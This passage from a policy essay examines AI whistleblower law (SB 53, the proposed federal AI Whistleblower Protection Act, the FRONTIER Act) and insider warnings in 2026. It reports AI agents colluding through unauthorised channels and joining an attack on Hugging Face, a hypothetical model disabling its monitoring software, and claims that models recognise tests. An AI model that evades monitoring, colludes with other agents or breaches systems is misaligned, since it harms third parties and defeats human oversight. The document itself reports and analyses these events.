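| Protection | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, protection from retaliation | Covered employees of frontier developers | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's transparency rules | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, or covered colleague with authority to investigate |
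| SB 53, anonymous channel | Covered employees of large frontier developers | The same, if they believe it in good faith | The company, whose officers and directors see reports quarterly |
| California's general whistleblower statute | All employees, but not contractors | Any violation of law, including SB 53 | Government or law enforcement agency, manager, colleague with authority to investigate, or public body holding an inquiry |
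| Federal trade-secret immunity | People who disclose a trade secret in confidence | A suspected violation of law | Government official or lawyer |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone with information for the SEC | A possible violation of securities law | SEC |

None of them protects giving evidence to a journalist or to an independent scientist.

### From officials to the public

The public may learn nothing about a report even after it reaches the Attorney General. The California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, reasoning that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Attorney General may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

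Some secrecy helps whistleblowers, because employees are more likely to call a hotline if they trust it to keep their reports confidential. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not requiring the Attorney General to keep reports anonymous or confidential. But the Act lets covered employees use an existing state hotline, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that officials must keep a caller's identity and information confidential during their initial review.

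From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also report every year to the legislature and the governor on the employee reports that the office has reviewed. The office must anonymise and aggregate the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or public safety. If the tester reported her 8 in 20 result in February 2026, legislators might learn eleven months later that the state had received, say, four reports about biological weapons. That could persuade them to hold a hearing, but a scientist could not use it to check her result, and nobody could tell from it which model to worry about.

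Officials may also have no legal way to stop a danger that breaks no law, even though SB 53 protects the employee who reports it. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

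An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish risk assessments of the models they use internally. In the final version, large developers send only summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

People outside the state government can't easily tell how much employees have used SB 53, because employees' reports are not public and the first annual report is not due until 2027. California's most prominent action against an AI company since the law took effect seems to rest on other laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, seeks $2,500 per violation, and calls the company a public nuisance. The suit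 may rest on other laws because the attack didn't injure anyone, and so may not have met most of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident. OpenAI had asked California in August to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

A lawsuit is one of the few ways a state official can put a company's internal evidence on the public record. In this case, the public had known about the attack since July, and Bonta's complaint draws at least partly on reports that OpenAI published. His office says that such attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an extensive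 and transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

Bonta has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Because the state's attorney general already alleges that OpenAI broke the law, an employee who does so has a fairly good claim to protection under the general statute, even if she doesn't work on safety, but a contractor with the same information does not. Whether the public sees the evidence will depend largely on what Bonta's office puts in its court filings and what the judge allows to remain sealed.

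## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would probably protect that contractor. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would be the first federal law written specifically to stop employers from punishing people who report dangers from AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsor the House version, H.R. 3460. The Senate bill was still pending in November 2026.

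### What an employee could report

The U.S. Senate bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or other means. "Emerging" means roughly as capable as the best systems of the time. The employee doesn't have to show that anyone has tried to steal a model, or that a theft would hurt people. The definition would probably cover Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak protection of its model weights, and Saunders's account of engineers who could get around access controls.

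An AI violation can be either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second meaning covers dangers that break no law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses the file-sharing service Napster to show why that matters. When Napster started in 1999, nobody knew for certain whether it was legal, and by the time courts had decided, newer sites were using slightly different technology that raised the question again.

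The employee needs only a reasonable belief that what she reports is a vulnerability or a violation. She doesn't have to estimate casualties, which SB 53 in effect requires when an employee reports a danger. A chatbot that coaches people to kill themselves could qualify as a danger to public health even though the deaths happen one at a time.

The bill is narrower than California law in one respect, because the only legal violations it covers are federal ones. A company that ignores the safety framework SB 53 requires it to follow breaks state law, but an employee who reported this would have no federal protection unless there was also a specific danger. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes also covering violations of state AI laws. Luskin would go further and cover any failure by a company to follow its own safety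 procedures. This would make a difference in a case like the rushed testing of GPT-4o. Even the unhappy testers expected the model to pass, so they would have struggled to point to a specific danger, but they could easily have said which step the company hurried.

### How courts have read the danger standard

The words "substantial and specific danger" also appear in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, so judges have some experience with them. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe, and she lost her job. In 2008 a federal appeals court hearing her case told judges to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A danger that would arise only in improbable circumstances doesn't qualify. In 2010 the court ruled that Chambers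 had disclosed a substantial and specific danger.

The tester with the 8 in 20 result would have a strong case under this test if her company were about to release the model. The harm would be grave and could come soon, and she has a measurement to support her estimate of its likelihood. A researcher who can only forecast that the next generation of models will escape human control has a harder case. Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill will probably not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms". Many of the best-known warnings from AI company staff are forecasts of this kind.

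The bill also differs from the federal employees' law in that the violation is the failure to respond appropriately to a danger, rather than the danger itself. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues write that no other federal whistleblower law contains such a condition. They expect it to place a double burden of proof on employees and to give companies a ready defence, because they could point to any response, however cosmetic.

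They slightly overstate the burden, since an employee would only need good reason to believe that the response was inadequate. The timing is a bigger problem. The engineer who finds that an unreleased model switched off its monitoring software in 6 of 300 sessions may be the first to notice. In that case the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so arguably there is no violation when she tells her manager. She could argue that the missing safeguards were already a failure to respond, or that the lapse might let someone obtain the model, but either argument would depend on a lawyer's ingenuity. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the words about the company's response, which would solve the timing problem.

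### Who is covered, and whom they could tell

The bill covers current and former employees and contractors in any job, so it wouldn't matter that the engineer works outside the safety team. It also has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a hospital or bank that uses AI as well as to OpenAI. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* considers the bill better than SB 53 because it protects more people and a wider range of disclosures.

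An employee could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. She could also tell a supervisor or anyone else at the company who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or deal with the problem. The bill would also protect people who testify or help in an official investigation.

The bill doesn't list the press, independent scientists or the public as recipients of protected disclosures. Bullock and Arnold conclude that disclosures to the media or watchdog groups will probably not be protected. Gitau and colleagues would protect an employee who goes public if official channels have failed to act within a reasonable time, if the employee reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious, or if the employee has good reason to think that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. Their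 proposal excludes classified information. It resembles the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter, but it would put the conditions in a statute and let a court decide whether an employee had met them.

Legal protection for going directly to the public has been described as unprecedented in the United States. It would be unusual for private employees, but the federal employees' law protected Chambers when she spoke to a newspaper. S. 1792 copies that law's danger standard but not its protection for speaking to the public.

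The right to tell any member of Congress could still matter a great deal to the public. A regulator may keep a report confidential for years, but a senator who receives the tester's results can publish them or question the company about them at a hearing. The employee would have to find a legislator willing to do this, and would then lose control over what was released. But she could hand over the evidence itself, whereas in a public statement she could share only her opinion.

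### What happens after retaliation

If the company dismissed the engineer after she reported to a Senate committee, she would first complain to the Department of Labor, under a procedure the bill borrows from a law protecting airline workers. The burden of proof would be much the same as under SB 53. If the department hadn't made a final decision after 180 days, and she hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, this option protects whistleblowers from the long delays common in government agency cases.

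S. 1792 gives an employee at least three years to sue, or six as Gitau and colleagues read it. But she must first complain to the Department of Labor, and the airline law allows only 90 days for that. The bill sets no other deadline for the complaint, so an employee who relied on the longer period might lose her claim.

If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The department or court could add any other appropriate remedy. She would receive no reward for the information itself. By contrast, the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. Luskin explains that Congress usually offers such awards only when it sets broad standards for an industry, which it hasn't done for AI.

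No contract could waive the Act's protections. Had it been law, a departing OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 general release could still have sued over retaliation for a protected report. The company also couldn't have forced her into arbitration before she sought relief, so the evidence would have been more likely to become public, though many cases would presumably have settled first.

### The gaps that supporters see

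Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill but say it would do too little for employees who haven't yet spoken up. Under the bill, a company couldn't enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but it could keep asking people to sign agreements that appear to forbid one. Bullock and Arnold are more optimistic and think a clear federal statement that such terms are unenforceable would reassure employees. That depends on whether employees hear about it. A lawyer would tell them, but those who read only their contract may well stay quiet.

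Sayidali and colleagues would rather make the restriction itself illegal, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for restrictions on reporting possible securities violations. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. They also observe that companies keep writing such restrictions into agreements despite this enforcement.

The second gap concerns outside evaluators and unpaid researchers, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. If a METR researcher reported that OpenAI had ignored a dangerous test result, the bill would stop METR from dismissing her, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from ending METR's access. Her colleagues might then lose their work, which gives her a strong reason to keep quiet. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a company's non-public system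 under a written agreement.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud against shareholders. The Department of Labor read the law narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. Companies could exploit a similar gap in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) until Congress closed it.

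The third gap is that the bill doesn't mention equity. Sayidali and colleagues worry that a court might not treat a clawback as retaliation, or might consider shares in a private company too speculative to value. The bill gives an employee a stronger argument than they suggest, because it forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. That could plausibly cover both a clawback and exclusion from a sale of shares. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets an employee recover vested equity. Recovering unvested equity is less certain, and they cite a California case, *Shah v. Skillz*, in which the court held that stock options are not wages.

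Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity and the remaining $240,000 to $312,000 or so in cash. If a court ignored equity when awarding double back pay, an engineer who was out of work for a year would receive about $480,000 to $624,000, close to her total pay for that year. But this wouldn't make up for a rise in the value of shares she never received, and she would receive it only after winning her case. Naming equity in the bill, as both sets of authors propose, would be a simple fix.

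Many employees also depend on their employer for a visa. An engineer who loses her job may have to leave the country before any court hears her case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work while a complaint is pending. They also propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, since even a large award to one employee costs a leading AI company very little.

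### Objections to the bill

Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from industry in mid-2025. On Lawfare's podcast *A Right to Warn*, Bullock said the strongest criticism of the bill was that it "doesn't go far enough". Most of the available objections therefore come from debates over similar laws or from supporters who anticipate them.

The most serious objection to the bill is that an employee could use a report of danger to take valuable trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold answer that the bill protects reports only to officials and people inside the company, so it would not protect someone who gave model weights to a rival. This is a good answer for most recipients, but members of Congress can make public what they receive. That could help evidence of danger reach the public, but it also makes it harder to promise companies that their secrets are safe.

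The bill may give trade secrets too much protection. It covers only a "lawful act" by the employee, and the existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials applies only to reports of suspected violations of law. If the tester hands over records of a danger that breaks no law, her company could argue that she unlawfully disclosed a trade secret and so lost her protection. A judge might reject that argument because accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could settle this by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

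Security raises a similar concern. A detailed report on how to steal a model would be useful to a thief, and congressional offices are not equipped to store such reports securely. An employee could give an agency the details and tell a senator only that the problem exists, but the bill doesn't require this. It does at least allow employees to report the weakness to someone inside the company who can fix it.

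Because the bill covers so many workers, it could also attract nuisance claims. Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended SB 53's narrower protection because of this worry, but Encode endorses the federal bill. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), published by Senator Coons's office, Gandhi says the bill "creates a vital safety valve for our AI ecosystem".

The reasonable-belief requirement should defeat the weakest claims. The airline procedure also lets the Department of Labor order an employee who files a frivolous complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, an amount that would hardly deter a well-paid engineer.

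### The bill's path through Congress

According to Senator Grassley's office, 22 groups soon wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, to support the bill. They argued that insiders' disclosures about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal" had given policymakers the evidence they needed to act.

Cassidy's committee controlled the bill, and Grassley chaired a different one. More than a year after the bill was introduced, it had six cosponsors, one more than at the start, and only one of them sat on Cassidy's 23-member committee, according to the tracking site Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The site showed no action since the day of introduction.

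In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, the leading Democratic sponsor, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. S. 1792 already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added them.

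Grassley then tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent in late September but failed, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Any single senator can block this quick procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The Legal 500 doesn't identify an objector or give a reason for the failure, so it is hard to tell whether someone opposed the protections themselves or wanted something in return.

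That week, a Republican objection also blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), and wider negotiations stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). But Grassley said in July that the Senate had passed his whistleblower bill on federal contractors earlier in the year (Capitol Releases, 2026).

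*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) described a continuing push to add chip export controls to the defence bill. Congress had not finished that bill by then, so the whistleblower amendment had not become law through it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. If the final defence bill leaves out the amendment and S. 1792 doesn't pass before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill.

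The new majority may be more receptive, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. But Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so they will still need Republican support to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. The investigations could also begin before the employees whom committees want to question have any new protection.

### The FRONTIER Act and state protections

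In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft with its own whistleblower protections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the two then divided the draft. The rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would require companies to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside audits.

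It is unclear what happened to the whistleblower terms. Neither Saxena's summary of the FRONTIER Act nor the one in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) mentions them, though both summaries are short.

The FRONTIER Act would still make whistleblowers' reports more useful. S. 1792 would protect a person who tells an official about a danger, but it would give the official no new power to stop it. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Its new federal duties would also create more violations for employees to report.

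However, the original draft would also block state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the ban. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If this removed SB 53's whistleblower section without replacing it, the tester could lose her clearest right to report the 8 in 20 to a government official. Even if California's general whistleblower statute survived, she could report violations of fewer state rules. S. 1792 contains no such ban, so passing it alone would add to state protections.

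*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump had already tried to weaken state AI laws by executive order in December 2025, telling federal agencies to challenge them and consider withholding funds. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) warned that overriding state laws would remove critical protections for AI whistleblowers. Obernolte has supported both federal whistleblower protection and limits on state AI laws. These positions are consistent if Congress passes the protection before the limits or at the same time. By late 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

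Trump has also been hostile to new rules for AI companies. When leading AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, he dismissed their calls and described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN. But S. 1792 requires much less of companies than most AI bills do. As Bullock and Arnold point out, a company can comply simply by not retaliating against people who lawfully report wrongdoing. Trump's remarks therefore don't show whether he would sign the bill.

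## Open letters and public resignations in 2026

In 2026, without waiting for Congress to act, more than a thousand AI company employees publicly asked for the means to slow AI development, and one researcher's resignation post received more than 115 million views. This makes it hard to argue that the companies stop their staff from voicing fears. But very little of what the employees said was evidence that outsiders could check.

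### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day or so and later passed 1,300.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop" those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

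People with quite different views could therefore sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Joshua Achiam, who had criticised the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, signed this one, though he hoped the resulting controls would not be excessive.

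The 13 signatories in 2024 wanted concessions from their employers, and no current OpenAI employee signed by name. Signatories of the 2026 statement included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

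The large number of signatures is therefore weaker evidence of freedom to dissent than it first appears. A junior engineer at Anthropic who signed was agreeing with her chief executive. Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some may have been worried about reporters or online abuse rather than their managers.

Critics complained that the 2024 letter contained very little. The 2026 statement was even shorter, but readers found the signatures informative. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, calls such strong agreement among bitter rivals a warning that people should heed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

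Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the statement was "softpedaling". He compared AI to a bridge that some experts gave a 2–20% chance of disaster and others gave more than 90%. Officials would close such a bridge immediately, he argued, and its engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by promising better commutes. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes this criticism and partly agrees, but argues, probably correctly, that a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures. The vague wording makes the statement stronger evidence that concern is widespread, though it also makes it harder to tell exactly what people are concerned about.

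The public learned roughly how many insiders were willing to support preparations for a slowdown. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, estimated that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough, and they don't measure the views of employees who didn't sign.

Seventy signatories added comments, nearly all of them warnings. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, came closer to giving insider evidence. He wrote that models were doing more of the team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. But he gave no figures, and Anthropic had already disclosed in June that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the company's code. Hadfield wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI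 puts pressure on companies to cut corners on safety. He did not name any companies or describe what they had done, and an employee adding those details might well have had to break a confidentiality agreement.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher at Anthropic, signed the statement in July and resigned six weeks later. He had spent about three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood the risks but were racing to get there first because they didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

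Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal interview. But he came to believe that no company could safely build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

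According to Hindustan Times, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shocked Coxon a few days before he resigned. The report was about OpenAI's agents. Coxon's experience presumably helped him judge how serious it was, but he spoke out partly because of evidence that an outside evaluator had already made public.

Most of what Coxon wrote was a warning, but he reported one first-hand observation, that executives and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words for the press "express fear privately" (Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces the passage). He named nobody, so readers could not check this.

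Two senior Anthropic researchers then supported Coxon under their own names. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI systems, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

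The probability is a personal forecast, but Hubinger's claim that there is no plan is closer to insider evidence, because he is well placed to know whether one exists. An official who doubts him can ask Anthropic to produce a plan.

In an interview the day after his post, Coxon said that models recognise when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of working with them. If he is right, a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. Outside researchers can investigate this in released models but not in the unreleased ones he had worked with. He also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would have to in future. So he may have revealed no misconduct at Anthropic because he knew of none, whatever the terms of his confidentiality agreement.

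In November he claimed more specifically that Anthropic planned to begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as early as 2027. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports the claim without giving his basis or a reply from the company. Anthropic's internal plans could show whether the claim is true, but without access to them outsiders would have to wait to find out.

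Coxon's warning spread far beyond people who follow AI. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* describes a "freakout on Capitol Hill". Within days Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Coxon probably made it harder for the executives to stay quiet, but it is doubtful that he changed their minds. Amodei had already signed the July statement, Altman had spoken then of a need to pace development, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slower pace two days before Coxon's post.

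Anthropic employees had to stay for six months before any of their equity vested, and Coxon left two months short of that. He gave up the equity by leaving, so Anthropic did not have to claw it back or threaten him. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had risked equity that had already vested.

Coxon also kept his equity in OpenAI. At a Stanford University event on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich pressed him on whether the shares undermined his credibility, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Coxon agreed that the equity was "blood money" but said, "I like money, bro." After people mocked him online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. If anything, the shares gave him a reason to protect OpenAI's reputation, which makes his criticism of the company more believable.

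Other departures gave outsiders little evidence they could check. Reporter.gr mentions a safety researcher who left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in danger. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who had both signed the July statement, later resigned from Google DeepMind. The company's British contracts contain a lifetime ban on criticism.

### The New York City Council hearing

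On 5 October 2026 Coxon and Kokotajlo testified before the New York City Council, along with Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also spoke under oath. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that all of these companies except Meta agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). The council subpoenaed Musk's company SpaceXAI, which still did not attend.

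The former employees again mainly gave warnings. Coxon said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Turner said there was a reasonably high chance that American companies were building an adversary that might one day be more powerful than China. Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and slower development. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes no document or test result from any of them. In 2024, by comparison, William Saunders told the Senate about a specific weakness in OpenAI's access controls.

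The company representatives were no more specific when Menin asked each of them to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was remotely acceptable. She said companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

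Dwyer's refusal to give a number is defensible, since any number would have been largely a guess. But she did not make clear whether OpenAI had such a case for the models it was then training. OpenAI could answer that question with records, and the council would have learned more from the answer than from a percentage.

The council was considering ten bills, according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*. One proposal would give whistleblowers part of the fines AI companies pay for breaking the law. This could replace some of the pay a whistleblower loses. But if the company broke no law, there would be no fine to share, and the tester with the 8 in 20 result might receive nothing.

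### Looser restrictions or tolerated speech

OpenAI and Anthropic loosened some restrictions in 2024, when they retreated from non-disparagement clauses. This may have made it safer for Coxon to criticise OpenAI while holding its equity, which the company could have tried to recover under its old exit release. Mills and The Standard both discuss his shares, but neither mentions any attempt by OpenAI to take them.

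But those changes came two years before the July statement and mostly helped former employees, whereas nearly everyone who signed the statement still worked for an AI company. SB 53 is more recent, but it doesn't protect warnings to the public. Looser restrictions therefore explain some former employees' statements much better than they explain the July statement.

Another explanation is that employers tolerate speech that agrees with their stated position and leaves out technical facts. This fits the July statement well. The two companies that endorsed it had the most signatories, and Anthropic, which had called in June for a global mechanism to pause AI development, had by far the largest share of its staff among them. (Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, so its share might have been high without the endorsement.)

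But employees also spoke publicly against positions their employers seemed to hold. Earlier in 2026, nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged both companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it could use AI. Anthropic had refused to allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

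Individual employees also criticized their own companies in public. In a comment on the July statement, Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Hubinger said that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone lost a promotion over such remarks, but employees evidently did not need their employer's agreement to speak.

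The explanation holds up better for technical facts. The military letter, the comments on the July statement and Coxon's posts contained very little that a confidentiality agreement would normally cover. Employees could argue with their employers in public as long as they relied on opinions, general impressions and facts already known.

OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack a week before the July statement appeared, so employees could point to a real incident without revealing anything secret, as Marks and several others did. This may explain the timing better than any change in contracts. The number of signatories probably helped as well, because a company can hardly dismiss several hundred people over one letter. The fear of losing talented staff, which Wiblin emphasises, would also make companies reluctant to punish open disagreement.

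Jasmine Wang of OpenAI signed the July statement by name and added a comment calling for "a real slowdown option". In October, OpenAI dismissed her and two other safety researchers. The company said it did so because of how they had handled sensitive information, not because they had spoken out.

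## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

OpenAI has not said publicly what that information was. Along with Wang, it dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the company's main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator that examined the attack. All three deny mishandling anything. OpenAI may have dismissed them for helping outsiders understand a danger, or for putting valuable secrets at risk. Very little of the evidence that could settle the question is public.

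### METR's investigation of the July attack

On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on an investigation limited to seven questions. Two METR employees carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though OpenAI let them use its models for free to analyse the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on 26 August that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

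The public rarely gets insider evidence of this kind. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although by the company's own account its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising its systems after 13 July. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They could request records but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also agreed not to examine how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

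The access the investigators did get made a considerable difference. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR (2026) reports that both return visits greatly deepened the investigators' understanding and led them to revise their findings. OpenAI had planned for two days and deserves credit for inviting them back. If METR had published after those two days, its account would have been poorer, and readers would have had no way to know.

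OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

The scope of METR's work had caused friction inside OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak's job had drawn him into the dispute before anyone suspected a leak, and he says he voiced concern that METR would get too little access.

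### From a news story to the dismissals

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating a leak.

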